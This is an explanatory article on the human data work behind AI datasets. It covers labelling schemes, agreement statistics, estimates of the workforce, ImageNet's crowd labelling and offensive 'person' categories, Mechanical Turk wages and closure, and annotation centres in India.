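# The human labour behind AI datasets and how it is documented

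## Who makes the data for AI, and why their work goes unseen

Data work is the human work of collecting, sorting, labelling, writing, checking and grading the data that developers use to build or test artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most current AI depends on machine learning, in which a program learns from examples instead of following rules written by engineers. To build a program that recognises pedestrians, for example, engineers give it many street scenes in which people have already outlined the pedestrians, and adjust it until it produces the same outlines. Chatbots also learn partly from examples, as people write sample answers or choose the better of two. Annotation means attaching a label, outline, score or comment to an item of data, and an annotator is anyone who does this, whatever their pay, employer or training.

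An AI system still needs data workers after it has been built. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report from the German development agency GIZ, describes a cycle in which workers gather and clean the data, annotators label it, and engineers train the model. More workers then check the output, and they return whenever performance drops or the system is used somewhere new.

### From an order to ground truth

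A dataset begins with a client, the company or research group that orders the data. *StarFlow* (2025), a paper on software that turns a sketched flowchart into a file a computer can process, describes one such order. The researchers needed pictures of hand-drawn diagrams, each paired with the correct machine-readable version. They generated tidy diagrams from existing machine-readable workflows and asked people to redraw them on paper, on a whiteboard or blackboard, or with digital tools. This is slightly unusual, because people supplied pictures to match answers that already existed. More often, the client has pictures, recordings or texts, and annotators supply the answers.

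The client needs an annotation scheme, or codebook, which lists the permitted labels and the rules for applying them. This is usually written by a dataset builder, the person who decides what data to collect, which categories to use and who will label the data. According to *Reimagining Data Work* (2026), small groups of researchers and AI practitioners write most schemes and instructions, though in medicine clinicians and engineers may have to agree on the categories together.

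An extra detail in a labelling scheme can add many hours of work. Joan Kinyua, a former annotator who leads Kenya's Data Labelers Association, described this at a webinar summarised in WageIndicator's *Data workers and AI*. At first, annotators only had to mark objects such as a person, a tree or a house. Later, clients wanted to know, in every frame, whether the person was a child or an adult, and whether a car's indicator was on and on which side. Kinyua said that tasks that had taken two hours now took twenty.

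Next the client has to find annotators and test them. The *StarFlow* researchers used a for-profit labelling company, which they call the "Vendor". Its annotators wrote good technical English and had labelled data before, and most had studied engineering or computing. The researchers reviewed their work in detail and gave extensive feedback. An experienced annotator or trainer made the first version of each item, and a specialist then checked it for accuracy, completeness and fit with the guidelines. According to the paper, the annotators earned more than "fair market wages" in their respective countries, which could mean almost any amount.

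When several people label the same item, someone has to merge their answers by majority vote, by averaging, or by sending disputes to an expert. The merged labels become the ground truth, which engineers treat as correct when they train or test a model. At the WageIndicator webinar, Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who has interviewed data workers in some thirty countries, worried about the averaging. A company with a large number of answers can keep the middle of the distribution and discard the rest, and Casilli thinks this is why people with no medical knowledge now assess videos of surgery. Kinyua said that annotators who fail the quality check may get nothing for their hours, and a colleague, Ephantus Kanyugi, recalled that annotators had to meet a 95% target to be paid at all.

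### Measuring agreement

Where no answer key exists, dataset builders usually fall back on consistency. They give the same items to two or more annotators and see how often the labels match, which is inter-annotator agreement. The raw percentage misleads, because two people labelling at random will also match some of the time. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, Cohen's kappa:

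$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two annotators sort 100 comments into "toxic" and "harmless", and each calls half of them toxic. They would both say "toxic" by chance about 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5) and both say "harmless" another 25%, so chance agreement is 0.50. If they match on 80 comments, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

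Now suppose toxic comments are rare, and each annotator flags only 10 of the 100. Chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa falls to (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, even though the annotators now agree on 90 comments instead of 80. They agree that 85 comments are harmless and 5 are toxic, and each flags 5 that the other does not. They therefore agree on only a third of the 15 comments that at least one of them found toxic, and a client who wants a toxicity filter should care far more about that third than about the 90% overall agreement.

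Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing labels and scales on which small disagreements should count less than large ones. None of these statistics measures whether the labels are true, since two annotators who follow the same bad rule will agree perfectly. A low score doesn't prove that the annotators were careless either, because the items may be ambiguous or the scheme unclear.

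### Platforms, annotation companies and direct contracts

Annotators come to this work by three main routes. One is the labour platform, a website such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, Clickworker or Microworkers that passes tasks to workers it treats as self-employed. Platforms usually pay per completed task. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) notes that people on such sites count as independent "work providers". As GIZ explains, this status puts them outside minimum-wage rules and social security, and most receive no training in the quality standards that AI clients apply.

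Annotation companies employ or contract annotators directly and sell their work to clients. Some, such as Sama in Kenya and Uganda or CloudFactory in Nepal, specialise in AI data, while others grew out of general outsourcing and also provide customer service. Their annotators typically work in an office under a supervisor, on short-term contracts. According to GIZ, sharing an office lets colleagues support each other and organise, but also lets managers watch them more closely.

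Clients can also recruit annotators directly. Some technology companies keep small in-house teams for sensitive material, though labour near headquarters is expensive. Universities recruit more informally. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a study of research on language technology, used twelve annotators, ranging from master's students to professors, who fitted the labelling around their academic jobs. The estimated staff cost was about 6,300 euros. For *Looks Can be Deceiving* (2026), 179 school students volunteered through science outreach events to label building damage in aerial and satellite pictures.

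In practice, companies combine these routes. Microsoft runs its own internal task site, but outside vendors recruit the people who work on it. Casilli told the WageIndicator audience about an American company that hired a Chinese platform, which subcontracted to a Japanese one, which in turn subcontracted to a Spanish one that recruited workers in France. Clients also change routes as they grow. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbots, found its annotators. In 2022 its researchers chose prolific US-based workers on Mechanical Turk and later added others from the freelance site Upwork. By the time of Claude 3, the company relied on several data work platforms "responsible for engaging and managing data workers". Each added layer makes it harder for the developer to identify who labelled the data.

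### Invisible work

The phrase "invisible work" is older than the AI industry. Kaplan Daniels (1987), in *Invisible Work*, argued that people usually take "work" to mean what they must do to get paid. This leaves out unpaid work in the home and the effort of holding daily life and institutions together. Daniels wanted a wider concept because recognising an activity as work brings respect to the people who do it. Scholars have since applied the phrase to many other kinds of labour, and Hatton (2017), in *Mechanisms of invisibility*, found little consensus on what it means. Broadly, invisible work is work that a result depends on but that nobody sees, counts, credits or pays as work. With AI data, it helps to ask whether nobody sees the work, people see it but think it unskilled, or somebody is hiding the workers.

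Some data work goes unseen. *Invisible Labor in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2024) cites a team that built a browser plug-in to measure this work and found that Mechanical Turk workers spend nearly a third of their time on invisible tasks. The public also does unseen data work. In *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility*, Williams and Miceli (2023) point to reCAPTCHA, a test in which website visitors train AI for free by proving they are human.

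The labelling itself is easier to observe, but clients still price it as unskilled work. Kinyua told the webinar that data labelling requires no formal education and that companies often claim to pay what a nanny earns. Yet many labellers hold degrees, according to GIZ. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman offered an explanation in a 1995 essay, summarised in AcaWiki's *Making work visible*. Lawyers at one firm had a naive picture of a complex interpretive task that paralegals did for them, which Suchman attributed to the organisational or social distance between the observer and the work. Those lawyers and paralegals shared an employer, whereas an annotator and a client may be on different continents with several subcontractors between them.

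In an August 2026 interview, Democracy Now!'s *Exploited Data Workers in the Global South*, Casilli rejected the word "invisible" and said that AI companies hide data workers on purpose. One way they do this is through non-disclosure agreements. Casilli granted that these protect unreleased products, and that companies fear annotators who compare notes will bias the labels, but he added that silence also keeps workers from discovering that they have a common cause. Vague descriptions also hide the work. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) reports that some outsourcing firms sometimes describe their data work only as "call centre services".

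In the most extreme cases, people do the work that a company sells as AI. Casilli's team found 120 people in a shared house in Madagascar who watched supermarket camera feeds day and night, while a company sold the cameras in Europe as "smart". Alongside such cases, Williams and Miceli cite a survey of 2,830 European start-ups labelled as AI companies, 40% of which showed no evidence of using AI. The survey is weaker evidence of hidden labour than it seems, because a firm without AI may be using ordinary software rather than hidden workers.

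In *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, Star and Strauss (1999) wrote, "No work is inherently either visible or invisible." They argue that people see work through indicators, such as straining muscles or a finished object, and negotiate which ones count. One of their cases is domestic service, where the servant becomes a "non-person". The client of an annotation company may see few indicators of the work beyond a file of labels and an accuracy score.

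Williams and Miceli ask to whom the work is invisible, a question they take from the researcher Noopur Raval. Managers can certainly see the work. GIZ describes workplace cameras and software that logs every action, times the handling of each item and flags idle moments. Kinyua spoke of monitoring through the annotators' own webcams.

More visibility does not always benefit the worker. Researchers in computer-supported cooperative work, the field in which Star and Strauss published, have long held that invisibility can have benefits. Suchman gave the example of an airline whose ground staff tracked planes to coordinate with one another. Management could use the same records to judge the staff, and tighter tracking threatened the leeway the staff needed to get planes off the ground. *The craft and coordination of data curation* (2022), a study of people who prepare research data for an archive,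 credits the warning about surveillance to Suchman and to JoAnne Yates, and concludes that some invisible work should stay invisible.

The ODI (Open Data Institute), a British research body, argues by contrast that neither public debate nor good standards will develop while decision-makers cannot see data work. The two positions are compatible because they concern different information. Advocates of data documentation ask for, among other things, a published record of who labelled a dataset and for what pay. Such a record exposes the client to scrutiny, while a log of keystrokes exposes the annotator.

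### How many people do data work

Nobody has counted the people who make data for AI. The figures people cite come from studies of online gig workers, who find paid tasks through a website or an app. These workers include translators and web designers as well as annotators. The most transparent count is in *How Many Online Workers are there in the World?* (Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany, 2021). The most quoted is in the World Bank's *Working Without Borders* (2023), which used two methods and got two very different answers.

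| Study | What the number counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Kässi and colleagues | Profiles registered on 351 platforms | 163 million |
| Kässi and colleagues | Profiles that had ever obtained work | 19 million |
| Kässi and colleagues | Profiles with 10 projects or $1,000 earned | 5 million |
| World Bank, platform data | Registered people, duplicates removed | 154 million |
| World Bank, platform data | Active workers | 52 or 60 million (the chapter gives both) |
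| World Bank, survey | People who did any online gig in the past year | 435 million |

Registering is free and most people who register never find work, which accounts for the steep drop within the first study. Even the 19 million is uncertain, because Kässi and colleagues had data from only seven platforms on how many users had ever worked. People also hold accounts on an average of 1.83 platforms, and correcting for this lowers the figure to about 10 million. A final correction, for accounts that several people share, should raise it to between 12 and 13 million. Kässi and colleagues report 8.5 million instead, apparently because they divided by the final correction factor instead of multiplying by it.

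The World Bank survey reached 7,015 people in 17 low- and middle-income countries who came across it while browsing, and the team scaled up their answers. The survey picked up workers on Chinese and other local platforms that web-traffic data miss, and it counted 106 million people for whom gig work is marginal. But the sampled countries had more gig workers than their neighbours, which pushes the total up. Compared with estimates based on Vietnam's official labour force survey, the team's figures were fairly close for people whose main work is online gigs but more than four times too high for all gig workers. The report presents 154 million and 435 million as lower and upper bounds. The 154 million figure is questionable as a lower bound, because the report itself estimates that well under half of those registered are active.

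Others have since counted these gig workers as data workers. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* attributes to the World Bank an estimate of 150 to 430 million "data laborers", but the Bank was estimating the number of gig workers. Casilli told Democracy Now! that the range looked suspicious and suggested about 160 million for 2021, which is very close to the count of registered profiles. The share of gig work that is data work is unknown. One estimate cited by the World Bank put microwork, which is made up of small tasks, at $0.1 billion of a $2 billion market in 2013, though its share of workers was surely larger than its share of the money.

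Counts of platform workers also leave out the staff of annotation companies, and company headcounts are unreliable too. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* lists one firm, Africashore, with 3,047,956 employees, an implausible figure that exceeds Walmart's workforce.

The evidence suggests that millions of people do data work, perhaps tens of millions including those who do it occasionally. Figures in the hundreds of millions are counts of accounts or of gig workers in general. All of these estimates use data from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so the current number could be much higher.

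Market forecasts, which consultancies sell, are a poor guide to how many people do this work because they measure revenue. *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, a 2025 report by Rojas for the news agency AFP, quotes a Grand View Research forecast that puts the data labelling market at $3.8 billion in 2024 and more than $17 billion within five years. Rojas also found experts on offer at $30 to $50 an hour and a Venezuelan annotator in Colombia earning 5 to 25 cents a task. If the market moved from low-paid tasks to expert work, it could quadruple in value while employing fewer people.

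## ImageNet and the crowd workers of Amazon Mechanical Turk

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million photographs, each labelled with a noun such as "husky" or "trimaran". Fei-Fei Li and colleagues began building it at Princeton University in 2007, and it became a standard dataset for training and testing programs that recognise objects. In 2012 a neural network trained on part of it won an annual competition by a wide margin, and most researchers in image recognition soon switched to neural networks. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk checked the photographs.

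Amazon opened Mechanical Turk in 2005 as a marketplace for small tasks that computers did badly. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) recalls that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called it "artificial artificial intelligence". A client, called a requester, posted a batch of tasks with a price for each. A worker who accepted a task could submit it or give it back unfinished, which Amazon called returning it. The requester could approve a submission and pay for it, or reject it and pay nothing.

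### From a dictionary to 3.2 million photographs

*ImageNet* (2009) describes how Deng, Dong and colleagues made the first version of the dataset. They took their categories from WordNet, a database in which linguists had grouped English words by meaning. WordNet holds around 80,000 noun concepts in a hierarchy, so that a husky is a working dog, a working dog is a dog, and so on up to mammal. The team wanted 500 to 1,000 good photographs for most of these concepts, about 50 million in all.

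The ImageNet team collected candidate images by typing each concept's synonyms into several image search engines. To get past the engines' limits on results, they added words from higher up the hierarchy ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave them more than 10,000 candidates per category on average. Only about one in ten search results showed the right thing, so people had to remove the rest.

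The ImageNet team could not have labelled the images themselves. An early plan was to collect 10,000 images for each of 40,000 categories and check each image three times, which would require 1.2 billion judgements. At two judgements a second, one person working nonstop would need about 19 years.

On Mechanical Turk, each worker saw a set of candidate images with the concept's definition and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the images that contained the object. Workers made mistakes and disagreed, especially about narrow categories, so the team collected several votes per image. For every category, at least ten workers first voted on a sample of images, and the team used those votes to estimate how likely an image was to show the object, given its yes and no votes. Two yeses and no noes made an image 97% likely to show a cat, but only 83% likely to show a Burmese cat. A third yes raised the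 likelihood for a Burmese cat to 90%. Workers then voted on each remaining image in the category until it reached a set level of confidence.

In the project's own check of 80 randomly chosen categories, a separate group of people found that 99.7% of the images matched their labels. The 2009 version of ImageNet had 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories, drawn from 12 branches of WordNet that included mammals, vehicles, tools and flowers. By the time labelling ended in April 2010, about 49,000 workers in 167 countries had sorted more than 160 million candidate images. The 2009 paper's account of the labelling calls the workers "users" and omits their number and pay. Other researchers later gave crowds much harder material, including medical images.

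The ImageNet team chose the categories, the sources of the pictures, the wording of the question and the level of agreement required. Workers judged only whether a given picture fitted a given word. They could empty a category by rejecting every picture in it, but they had no way to object to the category itself.

### The "person" categories

None of the 12 branches in the 2009 paper covered people. As the team worked through more of WordNet, they added 2,832 categories under "person". A dictionary has good reason to list insults, because people use them and look them up, but an image collection that copies the list files photographs of real people under those insults.

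Few people outside the field noticed ImageNet's "person" categories until September 2019, when the artist Trevor Paglen and the researcher Kate Crawford put ImageNet Roulette online. The program used a model trained on those categories to label portraits that visitors uploaded. It labelled some visitors with racial slurs and others as a "wrongdoer". That month the ImageNet team announced that their own review had judged 1,593 of the 2,832 categories, or 56%, to be offensive or sensitive, and that they were removing them along with about 600,000 images. Many of the remaining 1,239 categories, such as "philanthropist", named things that a photograph cannot show. When the team asked people how easily each remaining label called an image to mind, only 158 passed.

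The damage was smaller than it appears from these numbers, because most researchers trained their models on a subset of 1,000 categories, only three of which are kinds of people: baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver. But the slurs were still in a public dataset, which raises the question of who put them there.

The workers had some part in how images were labelled, since an image normally entered a category only after several of them had voted yes. But each worker saw only a few screens of pictures, with a definition someone else had supplied. A worker who doubted that anyone could see the trait in a picture also had a reason to guess what the requester wanted, because the requester could refuse to pay. Only the dataset builders could see the whole list of categories and remove any of them.

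The builders could have checked every label in the "person" branch, since one person could read all 2,832 in a working day at ten seconds each. Their best excuse is scale, but that applies to the full set of 80,000 nouns, which nobody could weigh one by one. They also had early evidence that some nouns make poor visual categories. Deng and colleagues noted that for some concepts the workers never reached a majority on any image, and took this as a sign that pictures could not easily illustrate those concepts. They also noted that "two-year-old horse" is hard to illustrate. These observations were a good reason to check new branches for similar nouns. Most of the responsibility therefore lies with the builders, though many other laboratories downloaded ImageNet over the following decade and seem not to have read the labels either.

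### Why data gets so little attention

ImageNet made its builders famous, which is unusual. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people building AI for uses where errors can hurt people, such as cancer detection, road safety and loans. Twenty-three worked in or on India, 16 on the United States and 14 on East and West African countries. The title quotes an interviewee who worked on healthcare in India.

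The interviewees said people preferred building models to working on data because it was better rewarded. A new model could lead to a publication, citations and a better job, while nobody tracked improvements to a dataset. Clients and funders were reluctant to pay for careful collection and annotation, and some still expected "magic" from the AI. The interviewees had learned on small, clean datasets at university, but 74% had to collect data from scratch.

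Sambasivan and colleagues use the term "data cascades" for early data problems that compound and cause harm later. They found that 92% of their interviewees had experienced at least one. One team in India built a model to predict where poachers would strike. When patrollers disputed the predictions, the team learned that most poaching attacks were missing from their data. Acting on the model could have sent scarce patrols to the wrong places and left other areas open to poachers.

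The researchers found their interviewees largely through contacts and mailing lists, so the percentages are weak evidence of how common cascades are in AI generally. All 53 interviewees were engineers, founders, researchers or managers. If people in those jobs feel that data work earns them no credit, annotators, who are several steps further from the publication, can hardly expect any. The reluctance to fund annotation affects annotators more directly, through low pay per task.

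### From a piece rate to an hourly wage

A price per task, or piece rate, tells a worker little about what an hour will bring in. The hourly wage also depends on time that nobody pays for:

$$w = \frac{\text{pay for approved tasks}}{\text{time on submitted tasks} + \text{time on returned tasks} + \text{time searching and waiting}}$$

Rejected tasks count in the bottom of the fraction but not in the top, because the worker has done them and gets nothing.

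A hypothetical worker labels images at 5 cents each and needs 45 seconds per image, which comes to 80 images, or $4.00, an hour. In a four-hour session, the worker spends three hours labelling 240 images, worth $12.00. Another 40 minutes go on looking for tasks and waiting for pages to load, and 20 minutes go on tasks that the worker has to return because the instructions are broken. The requester then rejects 12 images, which takes off 60 cents. The worker earns $11.40 in four hours, or $2.85 an hour, although every task they accepted seemed to pay at least $4.00 an hour.

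*A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) measured wages with a browser plug-in that workers chose to install. Between September 2014 and January 2017, the plug-in logged 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers. The median worker made between $1.77 and $2.11 an hour, depending on how the researchers handled overlapping tasks and short gaps between tasks. Only about 4% made more than $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum wage.

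The study also found that the average requester paid $11.58 an hour. Workers typically earned less because a small number of low-paying requesters posted a very large share of the work. One of them accounted for 405,709 of the logged tasks. Pay also varied by type of task. Transcribing data paid a median of $1.24 an hour, while the group that included verifying images, the task most like ImageNet's, paid $3.60.

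The median also gives people who barely tried the site the same weight as those who worked there regularly. Half the workers logged about six hours or less in total, and the median worker earned $11.90 over the whole period. The median therefore describes the typical person who tried the site better than it describes someone working full time.

Hara and colleagues concluded that returned tasks accounted for the most unpaid time, followed by gaps between tasks and then rejections. The first part of that ranking is doubtful. Returned tasks took up 45,778 of the 143,981 logged hours, but half of them lasted under 29 seconds and the average was over six minutes, so a minority of very long ones must make up most of those hours. The researchers had removed the longest and shortest 5% of submitted tasks as unreliable, but their totals show that they did not do the same for returned tasks. Workers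 also often reserved several tasks at once to stop others taking them. When the researchers merged the overlapping times, the total fell to 98,427 hours. During some of the "lost" hours, tasks were probably sitting in a queue while the worker did something else.

But workers probably spent longer searching for tasks than the study suggests. The 4,603 hours between tasks include only gaps of up to a minute, so a ten-minute search would not be counted.

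Only 0.6% of the tasks whose outcome the plug-in recorded were rejected, but a rejection could lose a worker future tasks as well as a few cents, because many requesters accepted only workers with a high approval rate. Over a third of the logged tasks had such a requirement. To avoid the risk, some workers may have returned tasks they had doubts about.

Toxtli, Suri and Savage (2021), in *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work*, measured the unpaid time of 100 Mechanical Turk workers over one week. A plug-in recorded which page of the site the workers were on and whether they were moving the mouse, scrolling or typing. They completed 40,903 tasks. Their median wage was $3.76 an hour for paid work alone and $2.83 when unpaid work was included. The researchers left out breaks and time spent reading instructions because scholars disagree about whether these are unpaid, so the true gap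 could be wider.

According to the study, workers spent 33% of their time on unpaid activities. If that were a third of all working time, $3.76 should fall to about $2.52. Dividing $3.76 by 1.33 gives the reported $2.83, which suggests that unpaid time was a third of *paid* time, or a quarter of the total. This isn't certain, because medians need not follow this arithmetic, but "a quarter to a third" is a safer summary than "a third".

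The most time-consuming single activity was doing tasks that timed out before the worker could submit them, at a median of 4.5 minutes a day. Watching for new work was the next largest of the broad categories, as some workers monitored favourite requesters' profiles at all hours. Nearly all workers (97%) visited their earnings page. Workers with "master" status, which Amazon gave to people with strong records, spent 23% less time on unpaid work than the others.

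### Platform workers in Venezuela and Egypt

Both wage studies describe Mechanical Turk before ChatGPT. Newer research examines platform labelling in countries where a few dollars buy more. In *Platform Extractivism*, Posada (2026) argues that data work platforms extract value from poorer countries in patterns set by colonialism. Drawing on research into three platforms in Venezuela, Posada contends that they took advantage of the country's economic instability to find cheap labour.

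In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, Posada recalled that a colleague, Florian Schmidt, had noticed heavy traffic to data work sites from Venezuela and could not explain it. Such traffic was expected to come from countries with large outsourcing industries, such as India and the Philippines. Posada, then a doctoral student who spoke Spanish, began studying the question in 2019 and had to do the fieldwork online once the pandemic began.

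MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022) describes Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan worker who joined the platform Appen while at college. Fuentes Anaya was studying for a well-paid job in the oil industry and wanted extra money in the meantime, but then the economy got worse. We cannot tell from traffic figures alone whether platforms went looking for people in a crisis or those people found the platforms themselves. Either way, the collapse of other jobs left workers with less power to refuse low pay.

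*Data Work in Egypt* reports survey results from a country with a less extreme economy. In 2024 the researchers posted their questionnaire as a paid task on Microworkers and Clickworker and received 639 complete responses. About three-quarters of respondents were men, and about three-quarters were aged 18 to 34. Most had a science or technical degree, and one participant in a later focus group wondered whether to stop mentioning an engineering degree to get more tasks.

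The report stresses that respondents earned an average of $58.76 a month from platforms, compared with Egypt's minimum wage of about $147. This comparison is unfair to the platforms, because respondents worked on them for only 12.3 hours a week, or around 53 hours a month, which is less than a third of a full-time month. The report puts their hourly earnings at $1.22, slightly above the Egyptian average of $1.01.

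The pay data are uncertain, however. Elsewhere the report says that men had earned an average of $54 and women $49 over the previous three months, or less than $20 a month. The $54 and $49 may be monthly averages. If they are not, the hourly wage would be well below the Egyptian average, which would reverse the comparison.

Collecting earnings can be hard for workers. One respondent said Clickworker held earnings for 39 days before sending them to PayPal, and the money then reached the respondent's card only at the start of the next month. Another 120 respondents said they used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to get what platforms owed them. Focus group participants also believed that their nationality lowered their pay, and one claimed that a task worth $20 in Egypt paid $450 abroad. Another participant said that a group of workers were banned when they complained together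 about a rate cut.

### What workers valued, and what it cost them

Among the Egyptian respondents, 83% said they did this work mainly because they needed the money. Many also liked working from home. Nearly half had another job, but three-quarters said they depended on platform work to pay their bills.

Working from home was especially important to some Americans. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) describes turning to Mechanical Turk in 2015 after a life-altering illness, when few employers offered remote work, and relying on it as a full-time job. Single parents, carers and disabled people came for similar reasons. Others took pride in their work. In *Turkopticon*, Irani quotes Sherry Stanley, a Mechanical Turk worker who lived on a farm in West Virginia, as saying, "I help build tech".

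Workers carried most of the risk. Kauffman lists suspensions by faulty algorithms, mass rejections of finished work, and security rules that could ban people for sharing an internet address with a relative in the same house. From 2020 Kauffman helped run Turkopticon, a workers' organisation that took such complaints to Amazon.

Amazon and its supporters replied that the site was never meant to provide a full-time living, and some added that workers had chosen to accept the pay. Kauffman answers that they had no meaningful choice. Workers who kept coming back presumably chose the work because they had nothing better available. That is a reason not to take the work away from them, but a poor argument that the pay was fair, since someone too ill to leave the house will accept even a low rate.

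On August 25, 2026, news spread that Mechanical Turk would close on September 30, which gave full-time workers on the site five weeks to find another job. According to Kauffman, only a fraction of workers saw the banner announcing the closure, and most of those Kauffman met heard about it from one another before Amazon's email arrived two days later. In its *Closure FAQs* (2026), Amazon Mechanical Turk promised to pay for all approved work and to automatically approve any work that requesters had not reviewed by October 30.

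## Annotation companies in India: who decides what a label means

Many AI developers had moved their labelling from platforms to annotation companies well before Mechanical Turk closed, partly because a company can train its staff and check their work more closely. Annotators at these companies have a salary and a supervisor. When the instructions don't cover a picture, they can ask someone, who then decides what the label means.

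For *Making Data Work Count*, Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2023) studied two annotation centres in smaller Indian cities and towns. One researcher spent 160 hours there in the summer of 2022, sitting beside annotators, attending training and riding the bus with them. The centres, which the paper calls Veera and Chandra, mainly hired local graduates in their twenties, and more than half the employees were women. The firm that found clients for the centres gave the researchers access and later saw the findings, so staff may have held back some complaints.

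### A working day

Nearly 100 people at Chandra worked for a client whose cameras and sensors let shoppers leave a shop without stopping at a till. When the system could not tell who had taken what, an annotator in India watched the footage and corrected the bill almost in real time. The corrections also became training data. Each week the client told Chandra how many people it wanted in each shift, generally asking for the most at night, from 10 pm to 7 am, when North Americans were shopping. Annotators had six days off a month, not necessarily consecutive or on weekends.

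On projects with a steady supply of work, annotators entered their tally in a shared spreadsheet every hour. One team leader set a minimum of 25 tasks an hour and said only those who reached it could leave for lunch. On another project, annotators compared online product listings to see whether two shops were selling the same thing, with a target of 250 a day. A junior team leader there watched for slow mornings because annotators who fell behind would rush in the afternoon and make mistakes.

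Work from the shops came in bursts, perhaps 6 tasks in one hour and 20 in the next, so an hourly target made no sense. Chandra instead used the average handling time, which is the total time spent on a type of task divided by the number of tasks. A report the next day showed each annotator's average in green if it met the figure agreed with the client and in red otherwise.

Checkers then reviewed the answers. If a checker changed one, the original answer counted as an error against the annotator. The accuracy score measured agreement with the checker, who could also be wrong. Managers combined speed, accuracy and "goodwill" into a single rating from 1 to 4. Goodwill covered obedience, helpfulness, flexibility and how often someone asked for time off. A helpful annotator who was often ill could get the same goodwill score as an unhelpful one who was never absent.

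The centre and the client set targets through a negotiation called benchmarking. Before a new kind of task began, annotators worked on a sample for about an hour, and the centre proposed their average speed as the target, which the client could refuse. On one mapping project at Veera, the centre thought 50 tasks an hour was realistic, but the client wanted 60 to 70. Managers were in a weak position to argue because they also hoped to sell the client a bigger team. Veera had started with five annotators for one large company in 2012 and had over 1,500 working for it ten years later.

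### What the numbers leave out

A one-hour trial is a poor guide to how fast people can work after weeks of the same task. A senior manager told the researchers that clients do not acknowledge this. The tallies also credit each answer to one person, though annotators constantly tilted their screens towards a neighbour to ask whether a shopper was picking up an apple or putting it back. Once, an adult entered a shop with three children, who ran around grabbing products that the adult kept rejecting. Three or four annotators shared the job, each following one child's video, and then agreed on the bill, but the system could credit only one of them.

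The most damaging gap concerns items that are hard to judge. An annotator called Teju could not tell whether a listing was for a film or a video game, and neither could the colleagues who came to look. One advised skipping it, because a drop in accuracy would lead to a meeting and a lecture.

This advice made sense because skipping unclear pairs raises an annotator's score. Suppose an annotator gets 250 pairs of products, of which 25 are unclear, and the checker overturns 1% of the clear answers and half of the unclear ones. The annotator would score about 94% by attempting every pair and 99% by skipping the unclear ones. But skipping leaves the hard cases out of the client's dataset, and the client was paying people because software could not match these products with confidence. Even if Teju's listing was impossible to classify, a note explaining why would have been more useful to the client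 than a skip.

### What annotators hoped for

For *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan interviewed 25 annotators in India, most of whom labelled images for self-driving cars. All had studied engineering or technology, and more than half saw annotation as a first step towards becoming an AI engineer. Employers encouraged this idea by advertising the job as part of the AI boom and testing applicants in programming languages such as C, although none of the 25 had to write code at work.

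Only one of the annotators moved into data science, thanks to online courses rather than annotation experience. Annotators typically became checkers after six months, but only two people rose above senior checker. One annotator's biggest complaint was that pay never rose without a promotion. Another said companies preferred new graduates because experienced annotators expected more money.

The researchers also interviewed ten people who managed annotation projects in several countries, and twelve engineers, researchers and product managers who used the labels. Requiring a degree made the job look technical to applicants, but one manager explained that it was a quick way to find people who could read instructions in English and use a computer. Interviewees who ran annotation companies said that annotators typically stayed for 12 to 18 months.

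All twelve users of the data ranked quality and cost as their top two concerns. Most knew very little about who the annotators were or how they worked. Only one company told annotators how much their labels had improved its model.

Annotation companies tried to satisfy these clients with up to three rounds of checks and rising targets. One annotator's daily target rose from 30 images to 40, then 50, then 65. Annotators commonly worked ten or eleven hours a day near a deadline, and none of those interviewed received overtime pay. Some of the insecurity may have been temporary, since the interviews took place during the pandemic and about a third of the annotators had lost a job because of it. Most still spoke well of the work and took pride in it, and one had enjoyed a video project because it showed snow.

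### The client's categories

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) argued in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* that the client's interests matter more than annotators' own prejudices, which researchers worried about biased labels had mostly blamed. In 2019 they did fieldwork at a company in Buenos Aires with about 200 data workers, and at a smaller one in Sofia that hired refugees and migrants from the Middle East. They also interviewed managers at annotation companies in Iraq, Kenya and India, and staff at a Berlin firm that used labelled images.

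Miceli and colleagues trace labels back to the client's product. The client turns its plans into a list of categories, managers explain the list, annotators apply it, and reviewers correct whatever departs from it. Annotators who are unsure usually ask a superior, whose answer becomes a rule, instead of debating among themselves. In time the categories seem obvious, as if anyone looking at the picture would have chosen them. Miceli and colleagues call this "symbolic power", the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term for the authority to impose meanings that people then accept as natural.

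Elisabeth, a reviewer in Buenos Aires, said that annotators bring questions to the reviewer, who asks the team leader, who asks the quality department, which asks a contact at the client's company. She was once certain of an interpretation, but when the client rejected it, she concluded, "I had been wrong all along."

One of the Indian annotators interviewed by Wang and colleagues took the opposite view of a similar correction. The annotator's team had labelled roadside grass in images for self-driving cars. The client rejected the work because the team had not separated dry grass from gravel, which the original guideline had not asked them to do.

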